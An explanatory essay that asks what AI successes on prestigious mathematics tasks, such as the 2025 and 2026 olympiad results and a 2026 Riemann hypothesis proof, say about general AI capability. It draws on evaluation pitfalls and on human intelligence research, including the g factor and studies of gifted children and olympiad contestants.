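# What success on one prestigious intellectual task implies about general AI capability

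## What a famous success is taken to show

People who succeed at certain prestigious intellectual tasks, such as championship chess or research mathematics, are seen as exceptional. When an AI system succeeds at such a task, many people infer that it is, or soon will be, generally capable. The latest case is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety, called the problem the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) describes the proof as an amazing feat that relied on tools specific to mathematics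 and may not carry over to much else.

Part of the trouble is that an achievement's prestige depends on its visibility as well as its difficulty. Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, points out that solving a famous problem is easy to understand and hard to do, so it impresses people outside the field. Inventing a fruitful new concept may be just as hard, but few outsiders can judge whether a concept is deep.

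### Four claims that one success may support

People who argue about the Riemann proof are often arguing about different things. A single success can serve as evidence for at least four claims:

1. **The system claim:** the same trained system does other tasks well.
2. **The method claim:** the technique that built the system will work on other tasks, perhaps after fresh training.
3. **The pace claim:** AI progress is fast.
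4. **The effects claim:** large effects on work and science will follow.

Headlines combine these claims. The title of Munchau (2026), *If AI can crack Riemann, it can do your job*, links a proof to the reader's job, which requires either the system claim or the method claim, plus the effects claim. The article is more careful about mathematicians, whom Munchau expects to stay in work making sense of AI-generated proofs. Yudkowsky's alarm rests mainly on the method claim. In the full statement, reprinted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, describes people who made the effects claim in its broadest form, taking an earlier batch of mathematical results as a sign that AI would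 soon "solve physics" and cure cancer.

Some commentators make none of these four claims. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, ask what a proof is worth if it gives people no understanding, which is a question about mathematics rather than the range of AI's abilities. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, remarks that the theorem itself will probably not change many people's lives. That may well be right, but it doesn't count against the effects claim, which is about what else such systems will do.

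AI can improve quickly at a prestigious task without much measurable effect on jobs or wages, as happened in 2025. In July of that year, AI models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by solving five of the six problems. Three months later, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that models had gone from inconsistent results on such problems to top marks within a year, which supported the pace claim, at least for mathematics. It also reported low success rates on realistic workplace tasks and little change in headline figures for jobs and wages, so the effects claim had almost no support. These workplace results are more than a year old and are no guide to today's systems.

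A general method can produce a narrow system. The transformer, a design for neural networks, brought large improvements in translation, image recognition and speech recognition, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but a system trained only to transcribe speech can't do anything else.

A system does not have to be general to have large effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists chess and the ranking of web search results in its glossary as examples of "narrow AI", meaning systems for one task or a few very similar ones, yet search engines changed office work. A capable system also does not automatically bring benefits. In one experiment described in the report, experienced programmers believed that AI assistance was making them more productive, but it slowed them by 19% on complex coding tasks.

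Finally, the pace of progress can differ between fields. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do, including solving mathematical problems that need novel insight. Within nine months, that entry was out of date. This is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at mathematics. But the list also included household work by robots, and a theorem about prime numbers provides rather little evidence of how fast robots are improving at that.

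### Scores, abilities and milestones

A test score records how many questions on a particular test a system answered correctly under particular conditions. The score is evidence of an ability, which is how well the system would do across all tasks of that kind, including ones nobody has tried yet. Examiners of people have long worried about the gap between score and ability, but it is easy to forget with machines. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report a good result on a set of mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability.

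A high test score can greatly overstate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that the performance of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, dropped by as much as 65% when researchers rephrased the test questions. A pupil who could solve a problem only in the textbook's wording would have learned something, but probably not what the mark suggests. One possible cause is contamination, where the test questions appear in the training data and the model recalls answers it could not have worked out.

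Researchers usually compare models using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example, Humanity's Last Exam, has over 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects. Models from early 2024 answered fewer than 5% of them correctly, and the best models of August 2025 answered about 26%. Because the questions stay the same, the two figures are comparable even if people disagree about what they measure.

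A milestone is a defined achievement whose date people forecast, or whose arrival they treat as a sign of something larger. The Riemann hypothesis was a milestone well before it was resolved. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said he would not want to meet an AI that could prove it (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). Benchmark scores rise gradually over many models, whereas a milestone is reached on a single day. The olympiad produced both a score, five problems out of six, and a milestone, because that score met the gold-medal threshold. A system that solved one fewer problem would have missed the gold medal and many of the headlines.

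### Spread and correlation

To reason from one ability to another takes two ideas from statistics.

The standard deviation measures spread, or roughly how far a typical score lies from the average. It is the square root of the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Expressing scores in standard deviations lets us compare scores from tests with different scales. IQ tests, for instance, conventionally set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above average, and only about 2% of people score higher.

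Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together. It runs from −1, where one score falls in an exact straight line as the other rises, through 0, where there is no straight-line relation, to +1, where both rise together in an exact straight line. As an invented example, suppose four AI models take a mathematics test and a contract-drafting test. The mathematics scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the contract scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 5.

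| Model | Maths score | Maths, in standard deviations from average | Contract score | Contracts, in standard deviations from average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 46 | −1.4 | 43 | −1.4 | 1.96 |
| B | 58 | −0.2 | 49 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| C | 62 | +0.2 | 57 | +1.4 | 0.28 |
| D | 74 | +1.4 | 51 | +0.2 | 0.28 |

The correlation is the average of the products in the last column: (1.96 + 0.04 + 0.28 + 0.28) / 4 = 0.64.

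That is a fairly strong correlation, though four models are far too few for a real estimate (the arithmetic is the same for four thousand). But D, the best model at mathematics, is close to average at contracts, while C, which would not win a mathematics medal, drafts the best ones. Individual models can differ this much because a correlation describes a group. If a similar model scored one standard deviation above average in mathematics, the best straight-line guess would put it 0.64 of a standard deviation above average in contracts. Its predicted contracts score would be about 53, rather than the 55 that a full standard deviation would give, with a wide margin of error on either side.

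Anyone who infers general capability from a famous success is guessing, based on a correlation between performance on that task and on others. Usually they do not know how strong that correlation is. Often they unknowingly assume the one they have seen in people, which may not hold among machines.

### How language models learn checkable tasks

The systems behind the Riemann proof and the olympiad medals were language models. A language model is an AI model that learns from very large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as answering questions, summarising or writing code. It is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples and predicts how each text continues, while the training algorithm slightly adjusts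 the connections to reduce errors. This gives the model broad knowledge but no particular specialty. Developers then refine it in a second stage, called post-training.

For mathematics and programming, the most important refinement is reinforcement learning, or training by reward and penalty, on checkable tasks. A task is checkable when a reliable procedure can verify an answer with little effort. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists the usual procedures: an exact numerical or symbolic match, unit tests (short programs that test whether code behaves as it should), the outcome of a game, or a check that the answer meets stated constraints. Proof checkers do the same for theorems. Lean, the language of Alpöge's proof, lets a mathematician write an argument so precisely that a computer can verify every step.

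The training runs in a loop. For example, the model might be asked to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It writes eight attempts, each with its intermediate steps, and three end in the right answer, 5,050. The checker marks those three correct and the other five wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the connections to make steps like those in the correct attempts more likely and steps like those in the wrong ones less likely, and the loop starts again with the next problem. Nobody has to grade the attempts or write out a worked solution, so developers can repeat the loop on an enormous scale.

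The loop needs a checker, and no program can mark a wedding plan right or wrong. Williams gives wedding planning as an example of a job that AI might still do badly even if it could solve the hardest problems in mathematics. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Marcus is about how far the need for a checker limits the method. They largely agree that the method suits whatever can be tested, and Yudkowsky counts AI research as testable. Marcus doubts that Lean or its library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics is of much use for open-ended problems in biology, business or robotics.

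Skill that a model acquires on checkable tasks may also spread to other tasks. Bengio and colleagues hold that better mathematical reasoning improves performance in other areas, and they name the verification of safety-critical software, complex scientific problems and AI research. Those fields are important, but they are all fairly close to mathematics, closer than drafting contracts or planning weddings.

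Famous problems impress outsiders partly because it is clear when someone has solved one, and that clarity also makes a problem well suited to this kind of training. So the intellectual tasks that make headlines are disproportionately those on which current methods ought to do best.

### The questions a judge must answer

After OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He wrote that the results might be a real step toward general AI, or a clever use of a field where answers can be checked, with no generality at all. To decide between readings like these, we have to answer the following questions, preferably in this order, because a mistake about what happened would make the later answers unreliable.

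1. What exactly did the system achieve, with how much human help, and after how many failures?
2. Why does the same achievement in a person tell us so much about that person's other abilities?
3. Do those reasons apply to a machine?
4. Is the trained system general, or only the method that produced it?
5. Across many AI models, how strongly does skill at one kind of task go with skill at others?
6. How closely does the famous task resemble the tasks one actually cares about?
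7. How much should the success change one's mind, given what one expected beforehand?
8. Which milestones would be worth watching for next?
9. Which of the four claims does the success support in the end, and how firmly?

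## Establish exactly what was achieved

News of an AI success usually gives the contest or problem, the company and the result. Six other facts can change what the result is evidence of, and announcements often omit some of them.

1. Which problems did the system solve, and how hard were they? The difficulty of a contest varies from year to year, and "open problem" covers everything from questions that defeated generations of experts to questions that hardly anyone had tried. Some turn out not to be open at all. In October 2025, according to Mentat's *The redemption proof*, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open problems from the famous list of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions that people had already published. Anyone who skipped this check took a good literature search for ten discoveries.

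2. How many attempts did the system make, and with how much computing? Suppose it has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which comes to about 87% for 100 attempts. If a checker then picks out the success, the headline will be that the system solved the problem, although it fails 98 times in 100. For a theorem this hardly matters, because one proof is enough. It matters a great deal for work that nobody can check cheaply, where a person would have to read all 100 drafts.

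3. What help did people give? They may pick a suitable problem, rewrite it in a form the system can process, give hints, or steer the system away from dead ends. If we ignore their part, we credit the system with their judgment, which is why it matters how far Alpöge guided Claude to the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

4. Who graded the result? A developer that marks its own system's work decides what counts as a gap in a proof, and it has an interest in the outcome. A proof checker such as Lean leaves much less to anyone's discretion, but a person still has to make sure that the formal statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind.

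5. How many failures went unreported? In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, and put the cost of each result at less than $2,000 of model use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many problems the company had spent $2,000 on without reaching a solution. Ten successes look the same whether the system solves most such problems or one in fifty.

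6. What could earlier systems already do? Without a baseline, an old ability looks new and a small step looks like a leap. This mistake inflates the pace claim in particular.

### The gold medals of 2025

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) get six problems, three on each of two days, and have four and a half hours a day to write proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42. In 2025 the gold threshold was 35, and 72 of the 630 contestants reached it. An advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think and an unnamed OpenAI model each scored 35, with full marks on the first five problems and nothing on the sixth. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called this "awfully impressive" and also pointed out that 26 school pupils had done better.

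Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined the difficulty of each of the five problems in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). It used ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | What a person needs to solve it | The two AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight | Solved, with pages of algebra instead of the insight |
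| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | A fair amount of case-by-case work | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | No correct answer |

An olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 paper had none rated between 25 and 50. A system that could manage problems up to 30 and a much better one that could manage problems up to 45 would both have scored 35, so their medals would not have shown which was better. This was bad luck, because only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or less, and Chen has given a 50 to only two other problems.

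AI had also solved problems of this difficulty before. Two months earlier, Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the USAMO, the American national contest, which has the same format. When the testing project MathArena gave the 2025 olympiad to publicly available models, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in the best of its four runs and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5.

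Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 13 points, too few for a bronze medal, and Marcus and Davis concluded from such scores that the two new systems were much stronger. Epoch AI agrees that something had improved, but calls it reliability rather than a new ability. The arithmetic supports this. A system that solves each of five problems half the time will solve all five in one sitting only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 90% per problem, the figure rises to 59%. Both new systems had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, which would be very unlikely if they still solved each problem only half the time. For practical use, this gain may matter more than solving one extra hard problem.

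The systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which may also be the part of the result with the widest relevance. No program can verify such proofs automatically, although human graders largely agree on what a valid proof looks like. Plenty of professional work also can't be checked automatically but can be judged fairly consistently by people. The medal was therefore some evidence, though only from fairly easy problems, that training could produce dependable work without an automatic checker for the final answer.

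But a single submission can come from many attempts. In MathArena's runs, the model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and the graders saw only the winner. This took ten to a hundred times as much computing and noticeably improved the scores. Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company's olympiad model "thinks for hours", but neither company published its cost per problem. The reliability that Epoch AI describes is therefore that of the whole set-up.

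### Why the silver of 2024 was in one way better

A year earlier, two specialised Google systems had scored 28 points at the olympiad, one short of gold. AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean and works only on mathematics, solved three problems, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. People had to prepare the questions by hand, and the systems ran for two to three days.

One of the three problems AlphaProof solved had a difficulty rating of 40, well above any that the gold-medal systems solved in 2025, so its silver-medal result was better if we judge by the hardest problem solved. Epoch AI, writing before the 2025 contest, was not very impressed by the solution. A person would prove a series of general facts about the function in the question and build on them, whereas AlphaProof applied the given property repeatedly to work through a long, tedious list of cases. AlphaProof also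 failed on problem 5, which about a third of the contestants solved. Human difficulty ratings are evidently a rough guide to how hard a problem is for a machine, which also limits the case against the 2025 medal. Problem 1 in 2025 was the easiest for people, but no publicly available model in MathArena's test solved it.

Medals also distort the result, because their thresholds depend on how well the human contestants do. Four complete solutions would have won gold in three of the ten olympiads before 2025, but in 2024 they won silver.

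### Help, grading and the claim of general methods

The two companies' 2025 results were not equally well documented on human help and grading. Google worked with the organisers, who supervised the test and graded the answers, and the newspaper Dawn reported that the IMO president had confirmed the score. Google also disclosed some of its preparation: extra training on theorem-proving data, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and general hints on how to approach olympiad questions. Human contestants get far more coaching than that, so this help does little to diminish the result.

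OpenAI ran its own test and hired its own judges. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on any result whose developer had not disclosed its method before the competition. Self-grading is the lesser worry, because OpenAI's proofs are public and anyone can look for gaps in them. The larger worry is that readers can't tell from the proofs how many runs the company made or how it chose among them. Epoch AI suspected that Google would publish a new AlphaProof score only if it was impressive. If so, the public record contains mostly successes.

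Both companies presented their systems as general. The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes them as general-purpose "reasoning" models, and members of OpenAI's team told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that they had "really prioritized general purpose techniques" over tools for mathematics. OpenAI's core team was three people, who spent two months on the final push. If the techniques are general, the contrast with AlphaProof matters more than the colour of the medal, because the same techniques might work outside mathematics.

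Marcus and Davis saw little reason to expect the companies' techniques to work on other kinds of problem, because neither company had explained why its system did so much better than earlier models. They also noticed that OpenAI's proofs read like an unrehearsed talk, unlike the smooth prose of other language models, and suspected that the system was not a standard language model. The style is weak evidence, since a model can write oddly and still be general. But their main point holds, because five olympiad problems could not test the companies' claim that their methods were general.

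According to a late addition to the article, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had got the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the same five problems using a multi-step procedure and careful prompting, with problem-specific hints in two cases. If a publicly available model could come this close, the gold medal showed less new ability than it seemed to, but the ability it did show belonged to a general system.

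### Perfect scores in 2026

The next olympiad, in Shanghai in July 2026, was more informative. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports that models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did so. The companies received the problems after the contestants had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. According to Xiaohongshu, the rules forbade any human intervention, and the organisers graded the solutions.

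Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, then gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. These scores are less reliable than the official ones because Das worked outside the official process. Still, six perfect scores from six developers are hard to attribute to luck or to one company's generous marking.

Six systems got perfect scores in 2026, whereas the best systems of 2025 scored zero on that year's hardest problem. About 1% of human contestants got perfect scores each year, which suggests that the hardest problems in 2026 were not much easier. The 2026 results are therefore good evidence of a new level of ability, while the 2025 medal mainly showed reliability. But because all six scores were perfect, they can't be used to rank the systems or to tell how much harder a problem they could have solved.

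It would have been a mistake to conclude from the sceptical analyses of 2025 that progress was slow. Epoch AI concluded that the contest had been uninformative, which left open whether progress was fast or slow. Marcus and Davis went further. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year, and they dismissed this as "pure fantasy". Fifteen months later, OpenAI published a result that the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal", one of the highest honours in mathematics.

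### 372 problems out of about 4,000

That result was one of many that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, all from an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, with special cases solved for another 27%. These figures yield several quite different success rates.

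| Count | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 372 problems with a published result | about 4,000 posed | 9% |
| About 234 problems fully solved | about 4,000 posed | 6% |
| About 234 problems fully solved | 372 with a published result | 63% |

The model fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given, though someone who sees only the published results might suppose that it solves most of them. All of the problems had been open, some for decades, and Leech and colleagues call the overall rate "insanely impressive". As a judgment of the model's mathematical power, that is hard to dispute, but a person with one particular open problem to solve should expect the model to fail.

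The success rate also depends on which problems are on the list. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, five times as high. A longer list may contain more problems that the model cannot solve, so the lower rate need not mean that the model had become worse. A success rate is therefore of little use unless the developer explains how it chose the problems. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published a week before the release by the mathematicians' advisory group AGMAI (2026), had asked AI companies for this explanation and for the number of comparable problems on which their models had failed.

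A cleaner solution is for someone else to fix the list of problems in advance, so that nobody can choose which problems to count after seeing the results. In February 2026 OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by outside experts, and shared its attempts in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 open problems that systems must settle within a fixed budget.

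The results in the October release had modest computing costs on average, and most needed little human help. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. The company had spent millions of dollars on its earlier solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

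These averages do not cover the most famous result, which Kontorovich praised. OpenAI's model proved that no nontrivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. This was a large step toward the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all these zeros have real part 1/2 and which Alpöge and Claude proved the following month. OpenAI said that its model's proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more than three hours of computing. So it would be wrong to conclude from the release that a Fields Medal result now costs a few hundred dollars.

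Of the results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, including this partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. Human readers have to check the rest. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research mathematics. The 17 manuscripts withdrawn or repaired are only about 2% of the 722, but four days is not long to read so many papers.

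The three withdrawals came from one mistake, which invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Other papers in the release also build on each other. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, for example, uses two other new results. So the 722 manuscripts are not 722 separate successes, and even the 372 problems are not fully independent tests of the model.

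OpenAI published the number of problems it had posed, so Marcus was only half right when he complained in October that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. But it released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and nobody outside the company could run the model at the time. Mathematicians could check whether a given proof was correct, but they could not find out whether the model would solve the same problems again.

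## Know why elite performance predicts broad ability in people

If a person had proved one of the major theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of us would assume they could also learn a language or understand a contract faster than average. Psychologists have studied such inferences for more than a century. The evidence supports the direction of the inference, but the link is usually weaker than people suppose and varies greatly between prestigious tasks.

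### Why one test score predicts another

The British psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews the research on this pattern before looking for a similar one in AI models. It reports overwhelmingly positive correlations across sets of tests, populations and cultures, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold. Some abilities could instead have come at the expense of others, since an hour spent on vocabulary is an hour not spent on arithmetic.

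Spearman proposed that a single quantity, *g* (for "general"), lies behind all the scores. In the simplest version of this model, a person's score on a test A has two parts:

score on A = *a* × *g* + specific part of A

The score and *g* are both measured in standard deviations from the average. The number *a* is the test's loading, or how strongly the test depends on *g*. The specific part is everything that helps only on this test, including practice, a particular knack and luck on the day.

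In this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. As in the earlier example of the four AI models, the correlation is the average product of the tests' standardised scores. If test B has the loading *b*, that product is (*a* × *g* + specific part of A) × (*b* × *g* + specific part of B), which expands to four terms. Three of them contain a specific part, and these average zero because the specific parts have no correlation with *g* or with each other. The fourth is *a* × *b* × *g*², and *g*² averages 1, so the correlation is *a* × *b*. If a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and an arithmetic test 0.7, they correlate at 0.56. A reaction time test with a loading of 0.3 would correlate with them at only 0.24 and 0.21.

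Researchers use factor analysis to estimate the loadings from the correlations. It explains the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved dimensions. In people, according to Krakauer, the first dimension, *g*, typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in scores. This is a large share for one dimension, but it leaves about half of the differences between people unexplained. *g* also does not depend much on who wrote the tests. When researchers calculated it separately from different sets of tests, the results correlated above 0.95.

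The 40 to 60% is a share of variance, which can be converted to a correlation between two tests. If every pair among ten tests correlates at *r*, the first dimension (the principal component, or weighted sum of the scores, that captures the most variance) accounts for *r* + (1 − *r*)/10 of the total. Shares of 40 and 60% correspond to correlations of about 0.33 and 0.56, so 0.5 is a reasonable, if slightly high, working figure for the correlation between two ordinary mental tests.

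Real scores do not fit the one-factor model exactly. Two verbal tests usually correlate more strongly than the product of their loadings on *g*, because they share something that an arithmetic test lacks. The psychologist Louis Thurstone objected in 1938 that a single factor hides distinct abilities, which may be the more informative part of a person's profile. John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analytic studies combined both views in a three-level hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what one has learned) in the middle, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

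The middle level matters for predicting one ability from another. Suppose that two reasoning tests each load 0.7 on *g* and 0.4 on fluid reasoning. They correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.65. A vocabulary test that also loads 0.7 on *g*, but shares no other factor with them, correlates with each at only 0.49. Success at mathematics should therefore predict ability at physics better than ability at writing novels, even if *g* contributes to all three.

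### How far the prediction goes

If scores on tasks A and B have a correlation of *r*, the expected standing on task B is *r* times the standing on task A, as in the example of the AI models. Actual standings vary around that expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

If *r* = 0.5, we should expect someone four standard deviations above average on A, a level about one person in 30,000 reaches, to be two standard deviations above average on B. The standard deviation around that estimate is √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87. A score three standard deviations above average on B is therefore 1/0.87 = 1.15 of these smaller standard deviations above the estimate, and the chance of scoring higher than that is about 12%. The table gives the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger correlation.

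| Correlation between A and B | Expected standing on B | Spread around it | Chance of being above average on B | Chance of exceeding 3 on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 79% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.87 | 99% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.60 | nearly 100% | 63% |

Only about one person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above the mean on any given task. If tasks A and B correlate at *r* = 0.5, scoring that high on A raises the chance of doing so on B about ninetyfold, to about one in eight. If chess and law correlate that strongly, a chess champion hired as a lawyer very probably won't be a bad one, but probably won't be an exceptional one either.

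The one-factor model explains why the predicted score on B is closer to average than the score on A. If each task has a loading of 0.71 on *g*, the two scores correlate at 0.5. Someone who scores four standard deviations above average on A has an expected *g* of only 0.71 × 4 = 2.8, because an extreme score usually reflects both a high *g* and a large part specific to that task. Only *g* carries over to B, so the expected score on B is 0.71 × 2.8, or about two.

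These percentages assume that the relation stays a straight line even at the highest scores and that scores follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Both assumptions may fail in the extreme tails. A study of 30,000 people would contain about one person at least four standard deviations above the mean, so researchers usually estimate *r* from people near the middle and extend the line. The few studies of people at the very top are therefore valuable.

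### Children who scored in the top 1 in 10,000

In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University. Its staff looked for children with high marks on school tests and gave them the SAT, an American college entrance exam for students about five years older. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, point out that nearly all such children would reach the top of the scale if they took the SAT at 17 or 18. They would then look equally good at everything it tests, because the questions would be too easy to show the differences.

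*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) followed 320 people who, before age 13, had scored at least 700 on the mathematics section of the SAT or 630 on the verbal section. About one child in 10,000 of that age reaches each threshold. The researchers grouped the participants by whether their two scores differed by more than a standard deviation.

| Group | Number | Average mathematics score | Average verbal score |
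|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger in mathematics | 185 | 729 | 473 |
| Similar in both | 62 | 719 | 632 |
| Stronger verbally | 73 | 556 | 660 |
| All children in the talent search | hundreds of thousands | 430 | 370 |

These averages allow a rough check of the formula at the extreme. The first two groups together include almost everyone who qualified through mathematics. Their average mathematics score was about 3.5 standard deviations above that of all children in the talent search. The two scores correlated at about 0.55, so the formula predicts a verbal score 1.9 standard deviations above average, which matches the actual figure. Predicting mathematics from verbal scores gives 2.0, compared with an actual figure of 2.4. Both checks are imperfect because the group with similar scores includes children who qualified through only one section, which raises the averages a little. Still, the straight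 line fit well even at this extreme, where it might have failed.

Even the children with uneven scores were broadly able. Those who were stronger in mathematics averaged 473 on the verbal section, above the 430 that Lubinski and Benbow give as the threshold for the top 1 in 200 of that age. But part of this breadth comes from the selection. The children had to do very well at school before anyone offered them the SAT, so a child with a great gift for mathematics but poor marks in other subjects may never have taken it.

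Most profiles were nevertheless uneven. Three quarters of the children in the first two groups were more than a standard deviation stronger in mathematics than in verbal ability. *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* reviews an earlier study in which only 18 of 144 gifted 13-year-olds were precocious both mathematically and verbally. The mathematically gifted did better on tests of non-verbal reasoning and spatial ability, and the verbally gifted did better on tests of verbal ability and general knowledge.

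The children's later degrees tended to match their ability profiles. In the sample of Lubinski and colleagues, 69% of those who were stronger in mathematics took a first degree in mathematics, engineering or the physical sciences, compared with 29% of those who were stronger verbally. For the humanities and arts, the figures were 8% and 42%. Some of this difference must reflect taste rather than ability, since a child with a verbal score of 473 at 12 could very probably have completed a history degree. People tend to build careers on what they do best, so their achievements look narrower than their abilities.

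Lubinski and Benbow report that 44% of the participants eventually earned a doctorate and 15% held a patent, compared with under 2% and about 1% of the general population. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* gives figures of 37% and 9% for 259 equally able children whom Duke University found in a separate search, so the result was not specific to one programme. But these figures do not isolate the effect of ability, because 95% of the 320 participants in the first group had skipped grades, taken college courses early or accelerated their education in some other way, and the high scores that identified them may have helped them get those opportunities.

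### What became of the olympiad contestants

The International Mathematical Olympiad matches the AI milestones more closely, because AI systems have taken the same exams. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000, using databases of mathematics doctorates and publications. Among contestants from the same country and year, each extra point out of 42 was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Points on the hardest problems predicted later success better than points on the easy ones, which supports Epoch AI's decision to judge the 2025 AI medals by the difficulty of each problem.

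The result for exceptional achievement is more striking. Agarwal and Gaule calculate that an olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from one of the ten best mathematics departments. That figure rests on few people, since only about nine of the contestants (0.2%) ever won a Fields Medal. The study is good evidence that school-age problem solving predicts success in research, which also involves choosing questions and inventing concepts. But because nearly all the outcomes it covers are within mathematics, it provides very little evidence about whether the olympiad medallists would have done well in other fields, such as surgery.

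Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024), in *Finding Young Einsteins*, matched 2,124 winners of major science prizes between 2010 and 2023 to the contestant lists of the mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology olympiads. Contestants made up 5% of the winners. Former mathematics contestants won 82% of the prizes that went to contestants, including 11 outside mathematics, which is more than the informatics contestants (10) or the physics contestants (9) won in all fields combined.

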